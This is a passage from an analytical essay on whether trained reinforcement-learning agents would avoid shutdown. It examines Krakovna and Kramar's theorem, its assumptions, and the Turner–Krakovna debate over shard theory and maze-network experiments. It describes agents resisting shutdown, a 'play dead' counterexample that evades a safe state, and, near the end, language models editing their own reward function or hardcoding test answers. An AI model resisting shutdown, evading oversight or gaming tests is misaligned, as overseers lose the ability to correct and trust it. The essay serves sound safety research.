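In larger environments than this example, patience also brings more distant states into the count. If the agent needs k steps to reach a state where it can then stay, the visit count is γ^(k−1)/(1 − γ), and the state qualifies only if this exceeds 1. At γ = 0.9, the state must be at most 22 steps away. At γ = 0.999, the value Langosco and colleagues used for CoinRun, the limit is about 6,900 steps. Krakovna and Kramar note that as γ approaches 1, n rises until it counts every recurrent state the agent can reach, and the guaranteed share of goals that favour avoidance rises with it.

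### From a share of goals to a forecast

Krakovna and Kramar assume that training picks the agent's goal uniformly at random from the training-compatible goal set. This lets them move from a claim about most goals in the set to a claim about what a trained agent will probably do. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, describes this as the assumption that agents are equally likely to learn any of the reward functions that lead to optimal performance on the visited states. Under this assumption, the share n/(n + 1) becomes a probability, and adding recurrent states to the environment can make it arbitrarily unlikely that the agent has learned a goal that favours shutdown.

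Thorstad notes that the meaning of "equally likely" isn't obvious when there are infinitely many reward functions. He suggests limiting rewards to a fixed range and rounding them, so that only finitely many functions remain. The problem doesn't arise within a single orbit, because a finite number of states allows only a finite number of shuffles. The forecast could also rest on a slightly weaker assumption than a uniform draw from the whole set, namely that a goal that favours shutdown is no more likely than each of its swapped versions.

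"Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents" shows only that, under its stated assumptions, power-seeking incentives can be probable and predictive in the sense of Rohin Shah's test. In a public exchange with Turner about the paper, Krakovna explained that "predictive" refers only to power-seeking. She agreed that the training-compatible goal set does not generally let us predict what an agent will do in a new situation.

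Krakovna also said in that exchange that the paper assumes a standard reinforcement learning setting and is not meant to apply to large language models, although some version of the result might hold for fine-tuned ones. Thorstad adds that the authors do not argue that situations like their shutdown setting are common, or that an agent's behaviour in them would be catastrophic. The model also does not specify whether anyone asked the agent to stop.

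Krakovna and Kramar end the paper with a list of six simplifying assumptions:

- The agent learns a goal during training.
- Training chooses this goal at random from the training-compatible goal set.
- The environment has finitely many states and actions.
- Rewards are never negative.
- The discount factor is high.
- The new situation is very different from training, in that the agent cannot get from the new state to any state it visited in training.

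They would like future work to relax some of these assumptions and to investigate how likely they are to hold. The proof also relies on two features of the set-up that are not on the list: the agent acts optimally for its learned goal even in the new state, and the reward for being off counts only once.

The authors did not train an agent or run an experiment. In *The Veto Variable*, a paper on why agents might resist human control, Clark (2026) calls their result "analytic, not experimental". He adds that it replaces one idealization with another, since the earlier theorems assumed an agent that is optimal for a given reward function and this one assumes an agent that has learned some goal consistent with its training. The proof uses CoinRun only to illustrate the goal set and a large change between training and testing. The game has no off switch, so the agents that ran past the coin never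 had to choose whether to shut down.

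## Which technical assumptions does the proof depend on?

In the example with 24 goals, a patient agent avoids shutdown whichever goal it has. Suppose we subtract 101 points from every reward, so that shutdown and the three rooms are worth −1, −96, −99 and −101 points in some order. At γ = 0.999, an agent that stays in a room collects the equivalent of 1,000 times its reward, so even the best room has a value of −1,000. Shutting down costs 101 points at most. All 24 goals now favour shutdown, which reverses the result of Krakovna and Kramar. They exclude such cases by assuming that no state has a negative reward. (Neither this calculation nor the later ones about the 24 goals come from their paper.)

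### Negative rewards

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that if two reward functions differ only by a constant, the same policies are optimal for both. The constant makes no difference because the agent receives it at every step, whatever it does. But this is true only if the steps never stop. In Krakovna and Kramar's setting, the agent receives a reward once in the off state and nothing afterwards, so shutting down avoids all later penalties and gives up all later rewards.

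Turner and colleagues avoid this problem because their terminal state pays at every step. Lowering all rewards by 101 then costs every plan the same amount, and the same six goals favour shutdown as before, at any γ above 0. The number of goals (out of 24) that favour avoiding shutdown therefore depends on the convention:

| γ | Off pays once, original rewards | Off pays once, all rewards lowered by 101 | Off pays at every step, either set of rewards |
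|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| 0.99 | 24 | 6 | 18 |
| 0.999 | 24 | 0 | 18 |

The effect was known before the work on power-seeking. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, studied an ideal agent that knows its environment and maximizes expected reward. They defined death as the point after which the agent receives no observations and takes no actions, and proved that the agent treats it exactly like a state that gives zero reward forever. Death keeps this value of zero even when designers shift the other rewards. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, death is the worst outcome, and the agent avoids any action certain to kill it at once. If all rewards are negative, death is the best outcome, and the agent seeks it. Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using this as a safety device, since an agent with negative rewards would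 destroy itself once it was competent enough to do so. Gunter and colleagues reply that such an agent would be fairly safe but not very useful, because it would shut down instead of working.

The same effect occurs in imitation learning when a second network scores how closely an agent's behaviour resembles an expert's and the agent receives those scores as rewards. Many implementations implicitly give zero reward for everything after an episode ends. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with three states, in which the expert walks from the first to the second and then to the goal. The agent scores about 0.3 for the first move, 0.477 for the second and almost nothing for walking back to the first state. With γ = 0.99, copying the expert earns about 0.77 by these figures, while walking back once before finishing earns about 1.06. Always-positive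 scores therefore encourage the agent to delay finishing, while always-negative scores encourage it to finish early. Kostrikov and colleagues solved the problem by learning a reward for the state after the end. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tests for such algorithms, includes a version of the example in which every reward is +1 or every reward is −1.

The proof assumes that rewards are nonnegative, but its conclusion can hold even if some are negative. If the agent is patient enough, it will avoid shutdown as long as it can keep collecting a single positive reward. If each of the three rooms is equally likely to have a positive or a negative reward, independently of the others, all three are negative only one time in eight. With ten rooms, it would be about one time in a thousand. The conclusion may fail when something lowers all the rewards together, such as a penalty for every step,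 which designers often include to make agents hurry. The maze agents of Brown and Young, for instance, received 1 point for reaching the goal object and −0.1 for every other step. An agent with exactly this goal, in a maze without the object, would do best to switch itself off immediately if that ended the penalties.

Whether the off state should give a reward once or at every step depends on what the agent cares about. If a robot wants the kitchen to be clean, the kitchen can stay clean after someone switches the robot off, so a single reward seems wrong. We could let the off state give a reward at every step and drop the assumption about negative rewards, but the proof would then cover fewer cases. For example, suppose the off state gives a reward of 100 per step, while the agent can visit a state with a reward of 90 only every second step and gets nothing in between. Shutdown is better,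 averaging 100 per step against 45. If we swap the two rewards, shutdown is still better, at 90 against 50. Apart from ties, the guarantee of n/(n + 1) still holds for very patient agents if n counts only the states where the agent can stay, as in Turner and Tadepalli's result for the junction.

### Patience

In the 24-goal example, the rooms are one step away, so they affect even an impatient agent's choice. Suppose instead that they are at the end of a corridor without rewards, and the agent reaches them on the tenth step. At γ = 0.5, a room with 100 points is then worth only 0.39 points at the time of the choice, so shutdown is best whenever its reward is 100, 5 or 2, as it is for 18 of the 24 goals. At γ = 0.9, the same room is worth 387 points, and avoiding shutdown is best for 18 of the 24 goals.

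An agent that cares only about the near future may therefore be easier to switch off. Gunter and colleagues mention steep discounting as one reason an objective might encourage shutdown even if it does not accurately reflect human values. But patience makes shutdown less attractive only because the rewards are nonnegative. In the middle column of the table, patience has the opposite effect.

The relevant γ is the learned goal's discount factor. Designers choose a γ for the training algorithm, and Krakovna and Kramar use a single value throughout, but an agent with its own goal might also have its own discount factor.

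### Infinitely many states and goals

The proof assumes finitely many states, and its guarantee depends on how many of them the agent can keep revisiting. An agent that runs forever in a finite environment must revisit at least one state, but it need not if the state includes a clock that never resets. Gunter and colleagues point out that an agent that learns while in use still fits the MDP model if we treat its memory as part of the state. But if the memory keeps growing, the agent never returns to an earlier state, so there are no recurrent states and the theorem guarantees nothing.

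A modified argument would cover some of these cases, although Krakovna and Kramar do not make it. If no two states have the same reward and the agent is patient enough, the argument needs only a single visit to a state instead of repeated visits. At γ = 0.999, a reward of 100 on the tenth step is worth 99 now, which is more than a reward of 90 for shutting down. The swap therefore works for any state that the agent is certain to reach within a fixed number of steps, even if it can never return. The patience required depends on how close together the rewards are, whereas in the original proof it depends only on the environment.

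When there are infinitely many goals, it is unclear what "equally likely" means, as Thorstad pointed out. Doubling every reward in a training-compatible goal gives another such goal, so the set is unbounded and has no uniform probability distribution. Amin and Singh limit each reward to a fixed range, as Thorstad suggests, but do not need to round it. The goals that fit an agent's complete policy then form a bounded solid with flat faces, from which we can draw a goal uniformly by volume. If the range is the same for every state, exchanging two rewards doesn't change any volumes, so the guarantee of n/(n + 1) holds for the whole set as well as for single orbits.

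But if the off state pays once, the choice of range can determine the result. For a very patient agent with three rooms and independently drawn rewards, the probability of avoiding shutdown is as follows:

| Range of rewards | Off pays once | Off pays at every step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | almost 1 | 3/4 |
| −1 to 1 | 7/8 | 3/4 |
| −1 to 0 | almost 0 | 3/4 |

Assuming that rewards are nonnegative can affect whether a goal favours shutdown. Amin and Singh rescale every non-constant reward function so that its lowest value is 0 and its highest is 1. In environments that never end, this doesn't change which behaviour is optimal. But if the agent stops receiving rewards once it shuts down, the rescaling can turn a goal that favours shutdown into one that favours avoiding it.

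### Ties

Designers often reward one thing and give zero for everything else, as in CoinRun. Suppose that a goal gives 10 points to one of 100 unvisited states and nothing to the other 99, and that from the new state the agent can reach only four of them, the off state and three rooms. The agent would prefer to shut down under one of the 100 possible goals, prefer to enter a room under three, and be indifferent under the other 96. The theorem's figure of three quarters therefore applies only to the four goals that give the agent a preference.

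In those 96 cases, the agent's choice depends on how it breaks ties. Krakovna and Kramar state their swap result for any goal that makes shutting down an optimal choice, including ties, but swapping two rewards of zero has no effect. This error doesn't affect the theorem's conclusion if an indifferent agent is at least as likely to keep running as to shut down. If it tends to shut down, 97 of the 100 goals lead to shutdown and the conclusion fails.

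Training cannot rule out an indifferent agent either. Amin and Singh note that a goal that gives every state the same reward fits any behaviour. If that reward is zero, the agent has no reason to prefer running to being off. Exact ties have zero probability when rewards are drawn uniformly from a continuous range, so how much they matter depends on whether learned goals resemble random numbers or sparse goals like "get the coin".

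### Could the agent have gone there during training?

Swapping the rewards of states the agent never visited during training is guaranteed to keep a goal training-compatible only if the agent could not have reached those states during training.

A condition that Amin and Singh take from earlier work by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell makes this exact. A policy π is optimal for a reward function R if and only if, for every action a,

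(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

Here R is the list of rewards, P_π contains the probabilities of moving between states under the policy, P_a contains those probabilities when the agent takes action a, and I is the identity matrix. The inverse matrix adds up the discounted rewards that follow from each state. The inequality therefore means that taking action a once and then returning to the policy is never an improvement. The calculation includes the rewards of states the agent never visited, except those it could not have reached.

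The following counterexample is not from the literature. In a training room, an agent can stay or leave. If it leaves, it enters the new state, where it can shut down or go into room A and remain there. During training it always stayed, so the training room is the only state it visited. The rewards of the training room, the new state, the off state and room A are 5, 1, 0 and 0 in some order, and γ is 0.9. For four of the possible goals, the values are:

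| Training room | Off | Room A | Value of staying | Best value of leaving | Fits the training? | Choice in the new state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0 | 10 | 4.5 | Yes | Shut down |
| 1 | 0 | 5 | 10 | 45 | No | Enter A |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 50 | 0.9 | Yes | Shut down |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 50 | 9 | Yes | Enter A |

The second goal is the swapped version of the first, and it does not fit the training because an agent with that goal would have left. Of the other goals in the orbit, two fit the training but leave the agent indifferent, and the rest do not fit. Two training-compatible goals therefore favour shutdown and only one favours avoiding it. Yet every condition of the theorem holds, and with one room available for swapping, the theorem should guarantee that at least as many goals favour avoiding shutdown as favour shutdown.

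The theorem also requires that the agent could not have reached the relevant unvisited states from the states it visited in training. CoinRun meets this condition because the coin stays put during a level, and an agent trained in a sealed simulator and used outside it would too. A robot trained in the warehouse where it will later work might not. If the robot could have gone somewhere and stayed there but never did, that is evidence against goals that value the place highly. It is much weaker evidence against goals with a high reward for being off, because the agent collects that reward only once. The problem is smaller if the agent explored widely, since it will have visited many of the places it could reach.

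### The way back to familiar states

Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent cannot return from the new state to a visited one. This keeps visited states out of the swaps, but leaving them out of the count would do the same. When rewards are nonnegative, a way back either makes shutdown less attractive or has no effect. Suppose the 24-goal example had a fourth door leading back to a training room that gives 20 points per step. At γ = 0.9, going back is worth 200, which is more than any reward for shutting down, so all 24 goals favour avoiding shutdown, rather than the 18 that do so without the door.

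The assumption matters more because it keeps the off state out of training. Suppose instead that, in training with γ = 0.9, the agent chose to shut down when it could have stayed in a room worth 5 points per step. Its reward for being off must then be at least 50. In a new situation, it would avoid shutdown only for a room worth more than 5 points per step. Good behaviour in training therefore carries over only if the new situation does not offer the agent much more than it gave up before.

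### Small changes instead of large ones

Gunter and colleagues' stability theorem concerns this kind of carry-over. They model shutdown as a set of "safe" states that the agent cannot leave. A policy is ε-optimal if, from every state, its expected total reward is less than ε below the best possible. An environment is (N, ε)-safe if every ε-optimal policy reaches a safe state within N steps on average, wherever it starts.

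The proof compares environments using a distance between states called a bisimulation metric. Two states are close if every action gives similar rewards in both and leads to states that are themselves close. Two environments are close if every state in each has a close counterpart in the other. The theorem is that if an environment is (N, ε)-safe, there is some δ > 0 such that every environment within distance δ of it is (N + 1, ε/2)-safe, provided that none of the new environment's other states lies within √δ of a safe state.

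The last condition excludes agents that "play dead", and a counterexample shows that the theorem needs it. Gunter and colleagues take a safe environment in which the off state gives no reward, and redirect every transition into that state to a new one. In the new state, one action gives a tiny reward δ and has a probability δ of moving the agent to a state from which it can get more reward; otherwise the agent stays put. If δ is 0.001, the agent appears to be off for about 1,000 steps on average and then resumes its activities. The two environments are almost identical by the metric, but in the modified one no nearly optimal policy ever reaches the real off state.

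A second theorem concerns language models and does not require a reward function. The state is the model's internal representation of its input, together with facts about the world that the model cannot observe. The actions are the pieces of text it can produce, and the policy is the model itself. Gunter and colleagues prove that a small enough change in the environment cannot make the probability of shutting down fall suddenly. If there is one safe state, the rate at which it falls is at most

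1/(1 − λ) · (1 + 1/(1 − λ)),

where λ is a number between 0 and 1 that is close to 1 if the agent tends to run for a long time before shutting down. The limit is 110 for λ = 0.9 but 10,100 for λ = 0.99, so it is of little use for long-running agents.

Gunter and colleagues acknowledge that the changes their theorems permit may be too small to matter in practice. They also expect the second theorem to become less useful as models improve, because a more capable model will better distinguish testing from real use, and its internal representations of the two will be further apart. Their definition of safety is also weak. An agent that resists shutdown for a while still counts as safe if it eventually shuts down, and any environment counts as safe if the agent has a tiny chance of shutting down at every step. These results do not contradict Krakovna and Kramar's, which concern drastic changes.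 Neither paper covers moderate changes.

### Training on more situations

Designers can also train agents on more of the situations they will later face. The proof assumes that the agent acts optimally in every state it visits, so a single training level with the coin in the middle would rule out the goal "go to the end of the level". Real training is less exact. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* analyses the case where only a small share α of the training levels distinguish the intended goal from a proxy. If scores range from 0 to 1, a policy that always follows the proxy loses at most α on average, so training that stops within α of the best average score can end with that policy. Minimizing the worst-case regret, which is the agent's largest shortfall from the best possible score on any level, prevents this because an adversary that searches for levels with a large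 shortfall will keep choosing the ones where the proxy fails.

The experiments used three grid worlds, including a maze in which a mouse looks for cheese that is usually in the top left corner. With standard training, the mouse learned to go to the corner instead of to the cheese unless the cheese was elsewhere in about 10% of the training levels. The regret-based methods needed 1% or less. The most advanced method could edit levels and was given the best possible score for each. It worked in all three worlds at every nonzero share of such levels tested, down to one in 100,000. When there were none to start with, it could succeed only if its edits could create them. Estimating the best score was difficult, and in a version of keys-and-chests, the level-editing method did worse than standard training when it had to rely on estimates.

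The guarantee covers only the levels that the adversary can produce, and it assumes that the designers can reward the right behaviour in them. For shutdown, training has to include situations in which the agent can shut down and is rewarded for doing so when it should. Broader training of this kind makes the agent less likely to meet a situation to which Krakovna and Kramar's theorem applies, but it doesn't change the share of goals that favour avoiding shutdown in the remaining situations.

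Some ambiguities are hard to remove by adding training situations. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that an agent trained on an evaluator's feedback may learn to simulate the evaluator instead of being honest, even if the evaluator makes no mistakes during training. The order of training also matters, although the definition of the training-compatible goal set ignores it. Brown and Young trained agents to fetch one object and then another, and found that the agents still valued features of the first object after the second stage, even when those features no longer earned reward. When the two objects shared a feature, reversing the order could significantly change the agents' preferences.

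Research on inferring goals from behaviour suggests what kind of variety in training would help. Amin and Singh showed that an experimenter who can rearrange an environment at will can work out an optimal agent's reward function almost completely from a small number of arrangements, which grows with the logarithm of the number of states. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) proves that two suitably different environments or discount factors can be enough for agents that choose partly at random. In both cases, however, the agent's behaviour doesn't reveal whether a constant has been added to all the rewards. The constant doesn't affect behaviour while the agent keeps running, but if being off is rewarded only once, the constant can determine whether a patient agent accepts shutdown. Varied training would therefore not settle whether the agent accepts shutdown unless the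 agent sometimes had the option of shutting down.

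## Do trained networks learn goals of the kind the theorem needs?

Krakovna and Kramar assume that training gives the agent a goal that a reward function can describe. Alexander Turner, the lead author of the theorems their proof builds on, thinks this assumption fails for the networks he worries about. In 2021, before the proof, he said on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, that maximizing an objective was not a very good model of human goals. Everyone trivially maximizes something, he said, since we can always write down an objective that gives 1 to the history that actually happened and 0 to every other. But an objective like that doesn't help us predict what anyone will do next.

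### What reward does to a network

In 2022 Turner published an essay arguing that reward is generally not what a trained agent optimizes. He was writing about policy gradient methods, the family of algorithms that Langosco and colleagues used for their agents. In the simplest of these, suppose the agent takes action a in state s and then collects a total reward of G. The algorithm changes the network's parameters θ by

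Δθ = α · G · ∇ log π(a | s),

where π(a | s) is the probability the network gave to that action, α is a small step size, and the gradient ∇ is the direction of change that makes the action more likely. Reward is only a multiplier here. It determines how far the parameters move and whether the action becomes more or less likely. Nothing in the formula requires the network to represent G or pursue it.

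Turner's example is a robot whose trainers press a button whenever it puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens the computations that led to the trash going in, such as recognizing trash and reaching for it. If the robot later learns what the button does, on Turner's account it has no particular reason to seize the button, because training strengthened its tendency to deal with trash. It even has a reason to leave the button alone, since pressing it would gradually make the robot care about buttons and put less trash in the can.

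Turner disputes the objection that training, by selecting agents that get a lot of reward, should produce agents that want reward. He argues that evolution selected animals for genetic fitness without producing animals that pursue it. Selection also favours everything that goes along with reward. If the target in every training level is the only red object, selecting for reward selects just as strongly for reaching red objects.

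Others think Turner generalized too far. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question posted to an online forum, recounts the writer gwern's argument that a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms do optimize reward. The obvious candidates are programs that search through possible futures before they move, such as DeepMind's AlphaZero, which plays chess and Go. Turner limited his essay to methods without such planning. He expected similar conclusions for many planning systems, but thought the answer probably depends on how much of the computation is search.

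Krakovna and Kramar can accept much of this. They cite Turner's essay as a reason an agent may not learn to optimize its training reward, and they count many other goals in their proof. But Turner also claims that reward functions are the wrong way to describe what trained networks pursue, and this claim does threaten the proof.

He and Quintin Pope had proposed a different description, shard theory, which began as an account of human values. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a notice from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, where Turner was a postdoc, describes shards as influences on decisions that form through past rewards and become active in particular contexts. For example, when seeing a friend smile activates a person's reward center, the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to tell a joke. This creates a "friendship shard" that affects the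 person's choices in similar situations. Applied to a neural network, the idea is that training produces several shards, and that the situation determines how much weight each one has.

### The exchange about the proof

Turner and Krakovna argued about her result in 2023 on the Alignment Forum, a website for research on AI safety. Turner objected first to the random-draw assumption, which he thought made the result inapplicable to the systems he cared about, such as language models. He also disliked calling reward functions "goals", because this confuses the signal that updates a network with whatever the network comes to pursue. He would rather call the signal a "reinforcement function".

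Krakovna agreed that the assumption was strong and might fail, but she had not meant the result to cover language models. She had used reward functions because the earlier theorems did, and she knew of no better formalism for goals. She asked Turner whether a shard is a policy, a utility function that applies only in one context, or some other mathematical object.

Turner had no alternative formalism to offer and did not think he needed one to reject Krakovna's. He thought experiments had already shown that the assumption was a poor approximation in some typical reinforcement learning settings. He also thought there had never been a good reason to expect a network to contain a function that assigns numbers to what it observes, agrees with the past training signal, and is then maximized as a discounted sum. He did agree that the result would not apply to language models, because Krakovna and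 Kramar's setting lacks the penalty that fine-tuning usually includes for moving too far from the original model.

Turner blamed his own papers for the terminology. He wrote that he regretted each of the thousands of hours he had spent on the power-seeking work and sometimes fantasized about retracting one or both papers. He was partly conceding a point to Richard Ngo, who had told him years before that optimal policies were the wrong thing to study. Turner had defended them as a simplification, like a physicist's spherical cow. Ngo replied that an optimal policy for anything like the real world would require infinite computing power, and that it resembles a cheat sheet more than a skill. He argued that studying such policies would therefore tell us about a different phenomenon, rather than a simpler version of the same one. Turner later added a note calling his failure to listen a serious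 error. He still thinks the theorems are informative about agents that contain a utility function and plan with it.

Filan sided with Krakovna, arguing that a policy can be optimal for a reward function even if no part of the network computes that function. He compared this to momentum, which is conserved in classical mechanics even if someone has put a label with the wrong momentum on an object. Turner had cited the CoinRun agent's critic, whose estimates peaked at a wall that the actor ran straight through. Filan saw the critic as such a label, so the actor's behaviour could still fit a reward function despite the critic's errors. He thought the argument would survive if Krakovna deleted the phrase about internal representations. She agreed that the proof doesn't need it, and changed the forum version to refer to an "implicit" representation of desired features. The paper by Krakovna and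 Kramar keeps the older wording.

Filan is right about the mathematics, since the proof uses a goal only to determine which actions are optimal. But his defence weakens the assumption that the agent has a goal. If that assumption means only that some reward function fits the agent's behaviour, it is almost empty, because a function that rewards every state equally fits any behaviour. The forecast then depends entirely on which goals are likely. Filan also asked what evidence showed that Turner's main example, an agent that looks for cheese in a maze, was not optimal for any reward function that fitted its training.

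### What the maze agent pursues

Langosco and colleagues trained this agent, which appears on the screen as a mouse, with the cheese always in the top right corner of the maze. When they moved the cheese, the mouse ignored it and went to the corner. They then trained more networks with the cheese placed at random within a square region in that corner. Networks trained with larger regions did better when the cheese could be anywhere in the maze, but they kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large.

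In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), whom Turner supervised, studied the network whose training region was five squares by five. It has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers, which process an image patch by patch. It receives the whole maze as input at every step and has no memory. By the end of training, it reached the cheese in nearly every episode. When the cheese can be anywhere in the maze, the network sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes heads for the top right.

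The team ran the network in 10,000 random mazes and kept the 5,239 in which it had to choose. In these, the cheese was outside the training region, and at some point, the "decision square", the path to the cheese split off from the path to the corner. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. The researchers then tried to predict its choice from three measurements:

- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top right corner
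- the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese
- the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese

A simple statistical model using all three distances correctly predicted the mouse's choice 82.4% of the time on mazes it had not been fitted to, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese". The mouse was more likely to go for the cheese when any of the distances was short. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has several goals and that context affects which one it pursues.

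The third measurement is the most interesting for the dispute. An agent that gives the cheese a fixed value and discounts by γ should care only about the number of steps to it, so cheese just behind a wall should be worth the same as cheese on the far side of the maze if the walk is equally long. Turner had predicted from shard theory that visual closeness would also matter, and Mini and colleagues report that it does.

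The evidence for this effect is weak, however. The two distances from the decision square to the cheese usually rise and fall together, so their influence is hard to separate. In a more detailed analysis, the team found that leaving out the straight-line distance reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point, and in a second batch of mazes it made no difference. Leaving out the distance from the cheese to the corner had a much larger effect, reducing accuracy to about 76%.

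These results also don't rule out a single reward function. The team suggested one that might work, in which the mouse receives some value on every turn for being near the top right, plus a fixed bonus for touching the cheese, and acts as if the game continues after that. They doubted that this would fit the details but had not tested it. They also suspected that the mouse's priorities change as it moves through a maze, which would be harder to reconcile with one fixed goal. Testing this would require comparing its choices at several squares in the same maze, rather than at just one.

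### Editing the network

Mini and colleagues also looked inside the network. Halfway through, its activity consists of 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers. In 11 of the channels, high values marked the location of the cheese. To test whether this was what the channels contributed, the researchers replaced the values in these channels with values recorded in another maze. The mouse's most likely move at the decision square changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore mostly carry the location of the cheese, but they also have some other influence.

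The researchers could then redirect the mouse by setting a single value in one of these channels to +5.5. The mouse often ignored the real cheese and went to the corresponding part of the maze. The edit worked best for places near the route to the top right. The researchers measured success by the geometric mean, (p₁p₂…pₙ)^(1/n), of the probabilities p₁, …, pₙ of the n moves that lead straight to the target. Averaged over all squares in 13 by 13 mazes, this was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. A mouse that made each correct move with probability 0.647 would complete a ten-step path without a mistake or a pause only about 1.3% of the time. Moving the actual cheese worked better than either edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking it.

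In another experiment, they recorded the network's activity with and without cheese in the same maze, then subtracted the difference from its activity while the mouse was running. This made the mouse much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding the difference had no effect. With a similar edit for the top right corner, adding the difference drew the mouse towards the corner, but subtracting it did not keep the mouse away. Applying the two successful edits together produced both effects, which suggests that the two drives are at least partly separate.

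It is less clear whether the team had found a goal or a belief. Convincing a hungry person that the cheese is in another room would change where they go, but not what they want. The 11 channels may work like this, and Mini and colleagues note that subtracting the cheese difference often has the same effect as preventing the network from seeing the cheese. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy*, a later study of the same network, examined its last convolutional layer. Many channels there amount to directions such as "go up" or "go left". Following them leads to the cheese when it is in the training region, but often leads to the top right when it is elsewhere. The network may therefore be more like a route-finder that gives wrong directions in unfamiliar mazes than an agent that compares outcomes.

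Turner believes that the network doesn't represent and optimize a reward function, and he offered to bet on it. But he described the evidence as in some tension with the idea that it does, not as a refutation. Small networks of this type are also badly suited to searching through possible paths. A system that can plan might contain a unified goal even if this one doesn't.

### A bad prediction about cheese

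Turner replied to Filan that he had never denied that some reward function could be made to fit the mouse's behaviour afterwards. He objected that nobody could have predicted the behaviour by assuming that the mouse's goal was drawn at random from the training-compatible goal set. Training only constrains what a goal rewards in the training mazes, so in any other maze a goal in the set could reward the bottom left square or any other square.

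Suppose, for illustration, that each new maze has 100 open squares, with 12 in the top right region and the cheese on one of the others. If the goal rewarded one square chosen at random in each maze, that square would have a 13% chance of holding the cheese or being in the top right. The chance of this happening in ten mazes in a row would be about one in 700 million. Yet the real mouse mostly goes for the cheese or heads towards the top right.

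Turner's rival hypothesis was that networks develop drives related to obvious features of the situations in which they were rewarded. Before seeing the results, he used it to predict that the mouse would sometimes go for the cheese and sometimes for the corner, and that it would seek the cheese more strongly once it was near the corner. Other results also fit this hypothesis. Langosco and colleagues' mouse, trained to find yellow diagonal lines, chose a yellow gem over a red line in 89% of 102 trials. Both objects shared a feature with the lines it had been rewarded for finding. Under a randomly chosen goal, neither object would have had any special importance.

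Krakovna's claim was only about power-seeking, so she did not defend the random draw as a guide to such choices. If one more square in the invented example were an off switch, the random draw would reward it in only one maze out of 101. The draw would therefore still predict that the mouse will go somewhere else, even though it is useless for guessing which square the mouse will go to.

Turner then admitted that he had mixed up the two halves of Rohin Shah's test. He agreed that power-seeking is predictive if one grants the assumptions, and denied only that the assumptions are probable. He still considered the probability of power-seeking reasonably large. The maze results therefore count against one argument for expecting power-seeking, but provide little evidence about whether it will happen.

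### Several drives instead of one goal

Krakovna thought the theorem would hold even if Turner was right about shards. If a CoinRun agent learned both "get the coin" and "go right", it might pursue one in some new situations and the other elsewhere. She argued that picking a goal at random from the set covers this case, because it doesn't matter why a particular goal is in control. Shard theory might also mean that the set should include goals for which the agent's training behaviour was not quite optimal. The theorem would still apply as long as swapping the rewards of unvisited states gives another goal in the set. Turner replied that he didn't think the results covered shards, and that pursuing a goal in practice need not involve maximizing a discounted sum of anything.

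Krakovna's reply works only if the drive that determines the decision also gives weight to the distant future, because the proof adds up the rewards from all the agent's later visits to a state. A drive activated by the sight of nearby cheese may give weight only to the next few moves, which would make it similar to a very impatient agent. In the earlier example with three rooms at the end of a corridor, an agent with γ at 0.5 preferred shutdown for 18 of the 24 possible goals. The same would be true of a patient agent whose active drive covered only the next few steps.

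Shard theory gives a different reason to expect a mild form of shutdown avoidance. If drives come from past rewards, and nobody has rewarded the agent for shutting down, it probably has no drive to do so. A maze mouse that came across an off switch would presumably walk past it. This counts as shutdown avoidance under the theorem's definition, but the mouse would not be protecting itself. The behavior would also be easy to prevent by rewarding the agent during training for shutting down.

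Anything more serious requires drives that guide planning, and the people who developed shard theory expect such drives to lead to power-seeking. A December 2022 summary of the theory lists among its main theses that agentic shards will seize power. Turner told Krakovna that he still expects instrumental convergence in agentic systems with shard-based goals. Pope has pointed out that even the trash robot might want control of its button, so that no one can use it to change the robot's values. But Turner thinks the theorem gives no valid argument for any of this.

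Krakovna complained that words like "motivation" are too vague to show whether shard theory contradicts her assumptions. She said one advantage of a formal argument is that you can tell when it is wrong. Turner answered that it is "better to be informal and right than to be formal and wrong". His informal theory did make a prediction about the maze that could have turned out false. But nobody has derived a comparable prediction about shutdown from it, so we can't yet say how likely a network with several drives is to resist being switched off.

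### Do language models have stable preferences?

Unlike a maze network, which starts training with no knowledge, a language model has already learned from an enormous amount of text when reinforcement learning begins. By 2025 Turner had withdrawn one of his arguments for this reason. He had claimed that a desire for reward would have to develop early in training, before an agent could have any concept of reward. Language models already have that concept when reinforcement learning begins, so training could strengthen thoughts about reward that already occur. He now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, but still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not produce it spontaneously.

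Turner cites an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic gradually led a model towards editing its own reward function. The model did so in 8 of about 33,000 trials. Language models often cheat in other ways, for instance by writing a test's expected answers directly into a program. Turner argues that such cheating shows a model finding unintended solutions to a task, which is different from wanting the reward signal itself. A model that writes about getting a higher reward might want reward, but it might also be using the word loosely, imitating what it has read about AI, or treating reward as a means to something else.

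The theorem depends more on whether a model's choices fit a consistent ranking of outcomes. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) asked language models to choose between many pairs of described outcomes and found that the choices were largely coherent, and more so in larger models. This is evidence that networks have more than a jumble of local reactions. But in *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) found that the preferences models express can change a great deal with how a question is presented. A ranking that changes in this way would be a poor guide to what a model does in a new situation. Even a stable ranking would not be enough for the theorem, since a model can rank outcomes consistently when asked without planning its actions around that ranking.

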